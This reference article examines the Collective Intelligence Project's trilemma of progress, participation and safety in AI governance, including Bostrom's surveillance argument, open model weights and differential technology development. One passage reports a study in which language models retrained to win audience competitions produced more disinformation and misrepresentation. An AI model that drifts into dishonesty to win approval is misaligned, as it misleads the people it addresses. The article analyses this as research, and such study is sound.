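# The transformative technology trilemma: can progress, participation and safety be had together?

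## What is the transformative technology trilemma, and where did it come from?

The transformative technology trilemma is an account of how societies go wrong when they govern powerful new technologies such as artificial intelligence. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a small non-profit, set it out in its launch whitepaper in February 2023. The underlying problem is that a few companies, laboratories and governments decide what to build and how carefully to build it, and everyone else lives with the results.

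CIP's founders, including Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, think the usual responses to this problem share the mistake of assuming that one goal must be sacrificed. People who want faster technology assume they must accept more danger, those who fear the danger assume the public must be excluded from decisions, and those who want public participation assume technology must slow down. According to CIP, each approach fails in its own way. The founders propose improving how large groups make decisions, so that nobody has to choose a sacrifice in advance.

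### The definitions and the claim

CIP defines transformative technologies as "technological advances with a high likelihood of significantly altering society", and gives birth control, air travel and the Internet as examples. The definition depends on the size of the change, whether good or bad, so it includes engineered pathogens as well as contraceptives. The founders argue that these technologies all affect vast numbers of people, but that a small proportion of those people will probably determine the outcome, at least early on, from "a fairly narrow set of priors and assumptions".

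The founders define progress as "advancing technological capabilities", participation as "enabling public input and self-determination", and safety as "avoiding disproportionate risks". Progress here means capability alone, so a country could make a great deal of it without anyone becoming healthier or richer. The two parts of participation can occur separately, since a company that consults the public and then ignores the answers has gathered public input but has not increased anyone's self-determination. Safety allows some risk, although the founders never say what a risk has to be in proportion to.

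The founders' central claim is that existing camps "implicitly or explicitly assume the need to accept significant trade-offs" between the three goals, and that this "reliably leads to a set of three failure modes."

| Failure mode | Puts first | Keeps at a basic level | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Progress | Participation, through consumer choice and investment | Safety |
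| Authoritarian technocracy | Safety | Progress | Participation |
| Shared stagnation | Participation | Safety | Progress |

The word "trilemma" could mislead here. In the best-known trilemma in economics, a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, but not all three, because of how economies work. CIP attributes its trilemma to what people believe. Each camp it describes also gets only one goal in full, plus a minimum of another.

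There are also six ways to rank three goals, and CIP describes only three of them. Another appears, almost certainly by mistake, on the contents page of a PDF copy of the whitepaper on an Aalto University website, where authoritarian technocracy gives up participation *for progress* while keeping basic safety. The body of the PDF and the web version both have *for safety*, which fits the argument under that heading about strict control in the face of danger. Still, the contents line describes a coherent arrangement, in which a government or company shuts the public out to build faster.

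The PDF is probably the earlier text, because it mentions a discussion platform called Narwhal, as does CIP's launch announcement, where the web version has SpeakEasy. Otherwise the two versions describe the trilemma in the same terms.

In a shorter, milder statement from the Collective Intelligence Project on the Effective Altruism Forum, "market-forward builders", "risk-averse technocrats" and "participation-centered democrats" *tend* to make their respective sacrifices. That is much easier to defend than "reliably", since a few counterexamples don't disprove a tendency. The statement also makes explicit what the whitepaper mostly assumes: "Collective flourishing requires all three."

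### The fourth path

CIP defines collective intelligence as the ways a group sets shared priorities and acts on them. Examples include markets, elections, courts, standards bodies and the decision structures of universities. The founders credit these systems with a great deal, but they think that markets reduce complicated values to prices and that rigid democratic institutions cannot coordinate a response to global crises. Their "fourth path" is to research and develop replacements for these systems and additions to them, in two areas.

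One is value elicitation, or finding out what a group of people wants and combining the answers. Candidate methods include quadratic voting, in which a person can cast several votes on one issue but each extra vote uses more credits than the last (one vote uses one credit, two use four, three use nine), and liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. CIP also points to Pol.is, an online tool that civic technologists in Taiwan used to find statements with broad agreement, which then served as a foundation for legislation.

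The other area is the institutions that build technology. New technologies usually come from start-ups funded by venture capital, a model CIP considers dangerous for projects on which a whole society depends. Its first planned pilot was a "CI Corporation", which would cap its investors' returns. The two areas belong together because knowing what people want achieves little if no organisation has a reason to act on it. Huang explained the underlying idea in an interview recorded in Scott's *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*. At the AI laboratory DeepMind, where Huang had worked, Huang said intelligence meant behaving in ways that serve one's goals, as well as knowing things. A group can be intelligent or stupid in the same sense.

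The founders accept that some trade-offs between the goals may be unavoidable. People should decide these, they write, by looking at real results and using the best available ways of gathering information and preferences, instead of relying on "preconceived assumptions". CIP therefore objects to deciding the sacrifice beforehand, and a government that accepted slower progress after studying the evidence and asking its citizens would not be making that error. This concession also makes the causal claim harder to test, because an observer would have to know whether a camp had assumed its trade-off or discovered it.

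The founders also do not claim to have the tools ready. They admit that many promising mechanisms exist on paper but lack the data to show how well they work in different settings. CIP intended to supply some of that data through its own trials.

### From "How AI Fails Us" to the whitepaper

Much of the thinking is older than the organisation. Fourteen months before the launch, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, attacked "actually existing AI", their term for the effort they saw at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook to build machines that surpass people and work without them, which in practice puts money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. The group included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan.

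The paper compares this with Soviet planning. In a single year, Microsoft had put $1 billion, through OpenAI, into the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. Siddarth and her co-authors calculated that the ratio of capital to staff was about the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The ratio proves little, since Gosplan was trying to run an entire economy. Their more serious argument is that central planners fail because they cannot take in what people on the ground know, and end up optimising for narrow measures instead. The whitepaper makes the same objection to authoritarian technocracy.

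The 2021 paper also contains an early version of the idea that progress and participation can support each other. Siddarth and colleagues blamed slow productivity growth largely on technology that replaces workers without creating new tasks for them, and cited an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. They argued that technology that complements people would be both fairer and more productive. Their figures bear on AI only indirectly, because they cover several decades of automation that, as Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge, did not rely on the tools now called AI.

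The paper presents two bad options, "the binary of surveillance capitalism and a surveillance state", rather than a trilemma, and it offers democratic participation as the way out of both. By 2023, Siddarth was treating participation as one of three goals and had extended her criticism to her own side, counting a politics that puts participation ahead of progress as a failure too.

The treatment of safety changed even more. The 2021 paper acknowledged that work on AI safety had exposed real flaws, but grouped much of it with efforts to restrain the dominant programme rather than replace it. It also presented the fear of catastrophic AI as one of two visions that depend on central control. The whitepaper makes safety as important as the other goals.

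The name appeared in December 2022, at a two-day workshop at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2022*, the organisers asked participants to imagine designing a democracy from scratch. In *Generative AI and Democracy @ iWORD 2022*, Huang observed that a small team usually decides how a model behaves and what data goes into it, with little public involvement. She warned that such models may serve as newspapers or schools as people come to rely on them. She called for governance systems that do not "overly trade off progress, agency and safety", a problem that CIP was already calling the "transformative tech trilemma".

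This seems to be the first public use of the phrase, and it differs from the later text in two ways. It uses "agency" where the later text uses "participation", though the idea of agency remains in the "self-determination" half of the definition. The word "overly" also implies that some trading-off will happen, which the whitepaper acknowledges only after presenting the three failures.

Siddarth spoke on the same panel without mentioning a trilemma, but her talk shows why one might believe in it. In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, she praised the process by which doctors, patients and other interested parties in the United States shaped the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, with the help of independent experts, outside audits and deliberative panels. She added, "And also, it took ten years!" She said such a process suits a few decisions with very high stakes and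 very determined participants, but cannot work for everything. She hoped that language models could shorten the work by summarising and translating views and drafting statements people might agree on. She also said that better procedures would not be enough without coalitions strong enough to stand up to concentrated capital.

### The launch and the founders

CIP was still being launched at that point. Schneier's notes from the workshop, *Recreating Democracy*, describe Huang as "launching Collective Intelligence Project". The Collective Intelligence Project announced itself publicly two months later in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. In the post, the founders say they are publishing the whitepaper "today" and ask readers to share the news by "Mon Feb 6". In 2023, 6 February was a Monday, so the launch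 took place on that day or shortly before it. This is consistent with MyHub's *The Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), which shows that a user bookmarked CIP's home page, including the trilemma, on 16 February.

The announcement lists Siddarth, Huang and Jasmine Wang as founders, though later accounts usually list only two. Siddarth came from the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer and had worked on data cooperatives, while Huang had done AI research at DeepMind. Their money was a grant that originated with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in November 2022. They no longer knew whether they could spend it, so they were looking for at least $200,000. TIME reported that Huang left in September 2024 to join the AI company Anthropic, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang* page describes her as still advising CIP.

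### Named sources and probable influences

The founders name few intellectual sources in the whitepaper and use them only as illustrations. They mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make civilisation very easy to destroy, and the economic calculation problem, the question of how planners without market prices could know what to produce. They also quote the biologist Edward O. Wilson on humanity's "god-like technology". None of these is the source of the trilemma's three goals and three failures. In the launch post they relate the trilemma to differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but they call it "a useful companion" to that proposal rather than something derived from it.

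The influence of *How AI Fails Us* on the trilemma is therefore an inference, though a safe one. Siddarth was the paper's first author, and in her workshop talk she used the phrase "actually existing AI" and credited it to herself and her co-authors.

The trilemma may also draw on Weyl's own essays, though this is more speculative. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, which the 2021 paper cites, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as the view that experts should handle most of governance and policy. In *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, Weyl (2022) borrowed three systems of government from the computer game *Civilization VI*, Corporate Libertarianism, Synthetic Technocracy and Digital Democracy, to map technology politics. These clearly resemble CIP's market builders, technocrats and democrats, and the essay came out a year before the whitepaper.

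If the founders did start from this classification, they changed it. Weyl's technocrats want artificial general intelligence quickly as well as safely, which makes them closer to the description in the stray line on the PDF's contents page than to the technocrats in the body of the text. Weyl openly sides with the digital democrats, whose closest counterparts in CIP's scheme are the people CIP accuses of stagnation.

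## Do the three failure modes describe real positions?

CIP gives each failure mode a single paragraph and names few people who hold the view. People who support unrestrained markets are easy to find, but the account of the technocrats relies partly on a misreading of Nick Bostrom, and the account of the participatory camp combines groups that want different things.

### Capitalist acceleration

People who favor this path believe that free markets and the pursuit of profit are the best way to get technological progress. As the Collective Intelligence Project describes it, investors fund start-ups that aim for growth, and anyone with the resources to take a risk may take it. But other people often bear the consequences. A start-up that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter a pathogen endangers people who never bought its product or its shares, and with minimal regulation nobody checks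 its work.

The founders' other examples are venture-funded companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), private attempts to offset global warming by altering the climate, and unregulated decentralised finance. They also credit markets with spreading decisions among many people and funding advances such as CRISPR itself. But people participate only by choosing what to buy and where to invest, which gives more influence to those with more money and none to those who are affected without buying or investing.

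The founders think the danger may be greatest with AI, because markets and AI systems can fail in the same way. A market reduces the many things people care about to profit, and an AI system trained by reward reduces its task to a score. If a company trains such a system to raise profits, the system pursues a simplified version of profit, which is already a simplified measure of what people care about.

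*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who goes online for meaningful connection. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts it as a daily active user, and it shows up in the market as quarterly revenue. Making the AI more obedient would not help, because a system that does exactly what its operator wants can still keep people scrolling compulsively.

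The founders write that the combination "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they don't show how likely that is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the more modest idea that competing for an audience makes AI less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou retrained the two models on the winning messages. They then used a separate model to check for false claims and other harmful content.

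Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the worst case, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Models that became less honest were not always more successful. Under one training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the retrained model beat the original only 50.08% of the time. These results support the founders' view of the direction of the effect, but they are little help in estimating the chance of catastrophe.

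Some people do hold roughly the position CIP describes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose supporters want fast, unconstrained development and trust free markets to guide it. The paper strongly criticizes the movement. Supporters would probably deny that they are giving up safety, since they expect faster technology to solve global problems.

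More moderate defenders of markets don't fit so well. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies with shareholders all over the world should develop AGI. This is very close to what CIP calls "investor agency", and Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. But the host government would set safety standards and could stop a company from releasing a product or developing a more advanced one. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and holds it tentatively. Still, his proposal shows that someone can rely on markets for participation without deciding to sacrifice safety.

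### Authoritarian technocracy

People who hold this position believe advanced technology is safe only if a few companies, governments or individuals control it. According to CIP, they also assume that public participation is dangerous, slow, hard to coordinate or likely to produce worse decisions. As technology becomes more dangerous, they want stricter control. The authorities then use technology to monitor everyone, which weakens privacy, free speech and due process.

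The founders' practical example is the Chinese government's response to Covid. They concede that this path takes risk seriously and may make it easier to coordinate a response to a pandemic. But they object that autocracy is fundamentally unjust and that people may stop accepting it, as in the protests against China's zero-Covid policy and the government's sudden reversal. If protective measures work only while people put up with them, a government that ignores the public may also lose the safety those measures provide.

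The founders' other objection is the economic calculation problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that planners without market prices lack the knowledge they need because it is spread among many people. One person knows that a ship is leaving half-empty, and another knows that a machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey much of this to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and because circumstances keep changing.

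Prices avoid the problem. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. Few of them need to know why the price rose. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI might overcome the computational difficulty of planning, but a faster computer would not by itself supply the knowledge that Hayek thought planners could never collect.

Hayek's argument applies less clearly to safety. He accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and judging whether a pathogen experiment is too dangerous depends heavily on that knowledge. The argument therefore works better against a government that wants to direct all technological development than against one that wants to ban a few projects.

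Hayek's argument is also awkward for CIP because his solution is the price system, which the founders blame for flattening people's values. They need another way to collect scattered knowledge, and this is one of the main things they hope value elicitation will do.

### Did Bostrom advocate total surveillance?

CIP's main theoretical example of authoritarian technocracy is Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. CIP's founders write that it "advocates for total global surveillance", which overstates what Bostrom claims.

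In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the materials.

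The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent every serious crime, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

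Surveillance is a response to some of these dangers. If any individual could destroy a city, the authorities would have to stop every attempt, which might require watching everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks and AI checks the recordings. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. But if the danger came from a weapon that gave an advantage to whichever state attacked first, domestic surveillance would not solve the problem and could make it worse. The world would need stronger global governance instead.

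Bostrom regards it as an "open question" whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He explicitly declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh these harms. In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer monitoring of companies that make DNA.

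Still, the founders' impression is understandable. Bostrom counts the hypothesis as a real reason to expand surveillance, warns that it may be too late to build the system once a threat appears, and suggests that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, likewise see the hypothesis as leading to "pervasive planetary surveillance". A fairer summary is that Bostrom thinks total surveillance would be necessary in some possible worlds, and that ours may be one of them.

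Bostrom's argument also has less to do with excluding the public than CIP implies. It supports the power to prevent acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and Bostrom expects that people would demand such a system after losing a few cities. But the argument doesn't require their consent, and under his hypothesis one dominant superpower could impose the solution on everyone else.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković takes the danger seriously but proposes other remedies: mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, and opposing totalitarianism because it may create people who want to destroy civilisation. The main illustration is Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but if Ćirković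 is right, an oppressive surveillance system could add to the threat it was meant to contain.

### Shared stagnation

CIP describes this path as a mixture of hostility to technology and worry that current progress is worsening climate change, inequality and discrimination. Its supporters often want more direct democracy and more local production, and they try, openly or not, to hold technology back. The founders value its emphasis on sharing power, protecting privacy and distributing wealth, but they fear that too little money will go to areas such as nuclear power, public health and new medicines. They also fear that people focused on local control will neglect problems that need international bodies or large-scale production.

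The policies CIP associates with this path range from regulation and antitrust, with recent EU policy as an example, to degrowth and calls to stop investing in technology. These policies don't obviously belong together. Antitrust authorities usually restrain dominant companies so that others can compete, often in the hope of more innovation. Regulators may simply want safer products, and they can write detailed rules without giving ordinary citizens much say. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted after the whitepaper appeared, describes AI as "a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. Such laws may slow companies down even if no one wanted stagnation.

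Degrowth is a better candidate. It belongs to a family of "post-growth" ideas, whose supporters reject the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. O'Neill and colleagues, who write from this tradition, want citizens' assemblies, more direct democracy and limits on the energy or computing power that AI may use. They prefer specialised tools under human control to AI agents that act on their own. They would clearly give up some progress as CIP defines it, because CIP counts only capabilities.

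However, they favour adopting technology selectively and democratically rather than stopping it in general, and they want AI to help meet people's needs and reduce resource use. They praise AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, as an example of how AI can speed up science. They also address large-scale coordination, suggesting that AI be governed as a global commons and considering an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

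Safety also matters a great deal to O'Neill and colleagues. They think AI could be a greater threat than climate change, and they expect their economic reforms to reduce that threat. It is hard to say whether they put participation or safety first. In fairness to CIP, O'Neill and colleagues published three years after the whitepaper, and they found very little earlier work connecting post-growth ideas with AI.

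### The three missing orderings

CIP does not discuss the other three ways of ranking the goals, and the analysis of them below is this reference's own.

| Ordering | Puts first | Keeps at a basic level | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | Progress | Safety | Participation |
| Approved slowdown | Safety | Participation | Progress |
| Open release | Participation | Progress | Safety |

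If CIP's three camps had one vote each and chose between two goals at a time, progress would beat participation, participation would beat safety, and safety would beat progress, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses a majority vote to another. The three missing camps produce the same cycle in reverse, so symmetry is no reason to discuss one set and leave out the other.

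A current example of closed development is the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would race China to build AGI. Government control might secure a basic level of safety, but most of the people affected would have no say. Bostrom points out that even if all Americans had an equal share in such a project, 95.8% of the world's population would have none. Americans might not have much say either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt's death.

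Bostrom also compares the distribution of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people own something equally and the rest own none of it, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. By this measure, ownership of a national project would be slightly more unequal than ownership of stocks, even if American citizens could really control the project.

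The omission is surprising, because people close to CIP, including Siddarth in the 2021 paper, had complained about this attitude for years. *A Widening Gulf*, a chapter of the book *Plurality*, also says many technologists see democratic participation as "an impediment to progress". CIP may have left the ordering out because it counts consumer choice as participation. On that view, a secretive lab that sells subscriptions belongs under capitalist acceleration. If buying a product doesn't count as participation, many AI companies would belong under closed development instead.

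A slowdown approved by the public would put safety before progress. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes a long-term moratorium among the possible ways to avoid disaster, on the grounds that finding and solving safety problems requires moving slowly. A moratorium endorsed by voters or a representative assembly would fit this ordering. CIP need not call that a failure, since the public would have chosen the trade-off. A government that imposed the moratorium against the public's wishes would give up both progress and participation, and none of the six orderings would describe that outcome. The agenda lists how to avoid authoritarianism as an open question.

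Open release puts participation before safety. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or retrain the models without asking permission. El and Zou were able to retrain Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B because their weights had been published. Open release gives people more self-determination, though it does not give the public any say in what the company builds. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. The danger is slight with these two small models, but releasing a model that could help an amateur make a deadly virus would create something close to the situation Bostrom fears.

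In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy, a precedent Bostrom mentions in a note. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy was part of the problem, because letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as before.

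## Must progress, participation and safety conflict?

CIP's founders think people have too readily assumed that progress, participation and safety conflict, but they never show that the conflict is imaginary. In the hardest cases, part of the apparent solution comes from changing what "participation" means.

### Strict and assumed trilemmas

The open-economy trilemma, which Marcus Fleming and Robert Mundell developed independently in the early 1960s, arises from how investors respond to differences in interest rates. Suppose a country fixes its currency to the dollar and lets money cross its borders freely. Its central bank then cuts interest rates to 3% while American rates stay at 5%. As long as investors trust the fixed exchange rate, they can earn two extra percentage points by moving their money to the United States, so they sell the local currency.

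To hold the exchange rate, the central bank must buy the local currency with its dollar reserves. This takes local money out of circulation and pushes interest rates back up. If the bank keeps putting the money back, it eventually runs out of dollars. It can keep only two of its three aims: low interest rates, a fixed exchange rate and the free movement of money. Before 1914, advanced economies generally had stable exchange rates and free capital movement, but little freedom over monetary policy.

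CIP describes no mechanism by which achieving any two of its goals would rule out the third. Each goal can also be partly achieved, so the practical question is usually how much of one people lose by getting more of another. For example, a public consultation that delays a product by a year slows progress but doesn't stop it.

CIP's statements over the years support three different claims. One is that the conflict may exist only in people's minds, which the whitepaper suggests when it complains about what camps "assume". Supporting this claim would take cases where people expected to sacrifice a goal but, with the institutions they already had, didn't need to. *The Reign of Cerberus* (2025), by the legal scholar Paul Stephan, discusses an argument of this kind by Anu Bradford. Bradford mostly blames Europe's weak technology industry on a lack of financial and cultural support for taking risks,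 whereas many people blame privacy law. If Bradford is right, Europeans could keep their privacy rights and still build much more. Stephan is less sure, and thinks that rights combined with a very cautious approach to new technology explain a lot of the EU's problems.

A more modest claim is that the conflict is real but better institutions can reduce it. The research programme of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) makes most sense on this view, because an imaginary conflict would hardly require new institutions. In 2024 CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* described the aim as ensuring that the three goals "don't have to trade off", which implies that they sometimes do now. The best evidence for this claim would be a comparison in which a new procedure achieved more of one goal than the old one did, without achieving less of the others.

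Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now a senior research fellow at CIP, gives an example in which participation and safety seem to have increased together. Members of a Taiwanese assembly on scam advertisements met in 44 rooms, and organisers used an AI model to combine their proposals. According to Tang, 85% of the assembly agreed with the resulting package and the rest could live with it. Legislators from several parties supported it, and impersonation adverts fell by 94% within a year. However, legislators might have passed equally effective rules without an assembly. Stopping fraudulent adverts also does little to slow technological progress.

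In *How AI and Democracy Can Fix Each Other*, a TED talk released in March 2024, Siddarth said it was "impossible to have any one of these things" without the others. This is a much stronger claim than CIP's earlier statement that collective flourishing requires all three, since a society can make progress without flourishing. She also warned that settling for two would lead to "either centralized control or chaos". The warning doesn't quite fit the claim, because if no goal were possible without the others, nobody could settle for two.

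Taken literally, Siddarth's claim is six claims, because each of the three goals would have to depend on each of the other two. A single lasting exception would refute it, and China looks like one. Stephan credits China with a good forty years and great advances in solar energy, electric vehicles and civil engineering, under a government that gives citizens little say. He also warns that a regime without accountability may stagnate, so Siddarth could reply that forty years isn't long enough. The zero-Covid protests support one of the six claims, that safety can depend on public consent. They don't show whether participation depends on new technology, and people held assemblies long before computers existed.

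### Bengio and Privitera's four policies

The most prominent use of the framework was in *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy*, a November 2023 TIME essay by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin policy organisation. Bengio and Privitera appealed to research on false polarisation, the tendency to overestimate how extreme the other side's views are. If people who worry about safety also want progress, and people who want progress also care about democracy, the camps may be able to agree on a good deal.

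Bengio and Privitera proposed four policies: investing in beneficial uses of existing AI, funding more research on trustworthy AI, making oversight of AI more democratic, and setting up procedures to monitor and evaluate AI progress. All four could go ahead together. A government could pay for a medical application of an existing model and also fund safety research, and neither would prevent citizens from overseeing AI companies.

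False polarisation means overestimating how much other people disagree with us, and correcting that mistake doesn't make the goals compatible. Everyone on a town council may want a bridge that is cheap, quick to build and very safe, and they will still have to choose. A policy of using existing AI better avoids some of the conflict by redefining progress as useful results rather than new capabilities. A hospital, for example, can benefit from an existing model without anyone building a stronger one.

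Bengio has more recently asked employees of leading AI companies to consider leaving them, as Craig Scott reported in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026). If many left, capabilities would probably advance more slowly, so he seems willing to accept less progress, in CIP's sense, for more safety.

### A model that could help make a pathogen

The four policies are harder to apply when a model is both useful and dangerous. To use our own example, suppose a company trains a model that speeds up vaccine research but could also help an amateur make a deadly virus. The company could publish the weights, sell access through its own servers while blocking dangerous requests, give access only to vetted biologists, or keep the model to itself.

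Publishing the weights gives people the most self-determination. A small laboratory in a poor country could adapt the model to a local disease without asking an American company for permission. But publishing is also the worst choice for safety, because the company could not undo it.

Now suppose the company keeps the weights, and a citizens' panel approves the restriction. The public has given its input, vaccine researchers still have access, and amateurs cannot easily misuse the model. But the small laboratory still needs the company's permission, so the panel has approved a limit on self-determination, the other half of participation. For anyone who wanted open access, the three goals seem compatible only because participation now means public input alone.

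The panel may still be an improvement for everyone else, because a company that restricts a model in secret gives people neither access nor a say. Panel members could decide who deserves access, who should inspect the company and how a rejected laboratory could appeal, without learning how to make the virus. But they might also vote to publish the weights, so public oversight is compatible with restriction only if the public, or its panel, wants restriction.

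Oversight has practical limits too. To judge the danger for themselves, panel members might need details that are dangerous to spread, and they could not deliberate for weeks after someone stole a model's weights. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly in advance to set limits within which officials may act quickly. An assembly could also review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately.

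How much conflict remains depends on how narrowly the company can restrict the model. If it can block only a small set of requests about viruses, most users will lose almost nothing. If the dangerous knowledge can't be separated from ordinary biology, students and researchers will lose a lot. Whether it can be separated is a technical question, and a panel can decide how to respond to the answer but can't change it.

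### Changing the order of inventions

The danger of releasing a model also depends on timing. The same model would be less dangerous to release if every DNA manufacturer already screened its orders and doctors already had vaccines against a wide range of viruses. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which Siddarth, Huang and Wang recommended as a companion to the trilemma when they launched CIP.

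The idea of differential technology development comes from Bostrom. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* states the principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." This means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it.

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, a ban can only postpone a dangerous invention, but the delay may be very valuable. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

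Some protective inventions make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for fossil-fuel power stations. Others defend people against attack or replace a risky technology with a less dangerous one. Sandberg's oldest example is the Mohists of ancient China, who helped besieged cities and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

Sandberg emphasises speeding up protective technology more than bans because bans have a mixed record. They work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single body can impose and enforce the ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Training the most advanced models requires huge data centres, but copying published weights requires very little. If the company in the pathogen case published the weights,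 governments that might have been able to control the model probably no longer could.

Differential development eases the conflict between progress and safety by treating progress as many separate technologies, some of which can speed up while others wait. Some conflict remains because whoever delays the risky technology gives up some capability in the meantime. It is also unclear who decides which technologies are protective. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma as a reason the public may struggle to help: the people a technology affects are rarely aware of it at the stage when they could influence it most.

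### Writers who find a real conflict

Other writers have proposed trilemmas about AI and technology policy, with different goals. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that regulation can serve human rights only if a government can enforce its rules on the main AI developers, has real power over the technology, and is firmly committed to rights. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Social Europe, 2026), considers democratic accountability, public control of AI infrastructure, and development fast enough to stay competitive.

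Stephan's trilemma concerns three policies rather than three goals. A government can leave innovation to private companies, regulate it with great caution, or direct it through the state. All three writers apply their schemes to the same powers:

| | What is missing, for Risse | What suffers, in Social Europe | The main danger, for Stephan |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Commitment to rights | Democratic accountability | Bad decisions by an unchecked leader |
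| United States | Governance | Public control | Deep inequality and destructive populism |
| European Union | Technological power | Technological relevance | Slow innovation and a political backlash |

Fortunato cites two events from June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its most capable models, and European users lost access overnight. The same month, Apple announced it would not bring Siri AI to iPhones in the EU, citing an impasse with regulators over the Digital Markets Act. Europeans had strict rules, but they could not keep Anthropic's models available or make Apple release its product.

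Even so, none of these writers describes a strict trilemma. Risse says a government could in principle meet all three conditions. He still uses the word because the three regimes are fairly stable and hard to reform, and because smaller countries must decide how to position themselves among them and will give up something important whatever they choose. Fortunato calls the trade-offs real but not inevitable, while Stephan sees a natural experiment that any of the three policies might win. None of the three powers has met all three conditions, which suggests that doing so is difficult, but three cases are far too few to show that it is impossible.

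These schemes test CIP's trilemma only indirectly, since none of them makes protection from catastrophe a separate goal. Fortunato's competitiveness also differs from CIP's progress, because every country can gain new capabilities but they can't all be ahead. A country might accept that spending a year consulting its citizens could delay its progress by a year, but it might not accept the risk of losing its lead.

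### Letting the public set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Tang (2026) hope that participation could help solve this problem of rivalry. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

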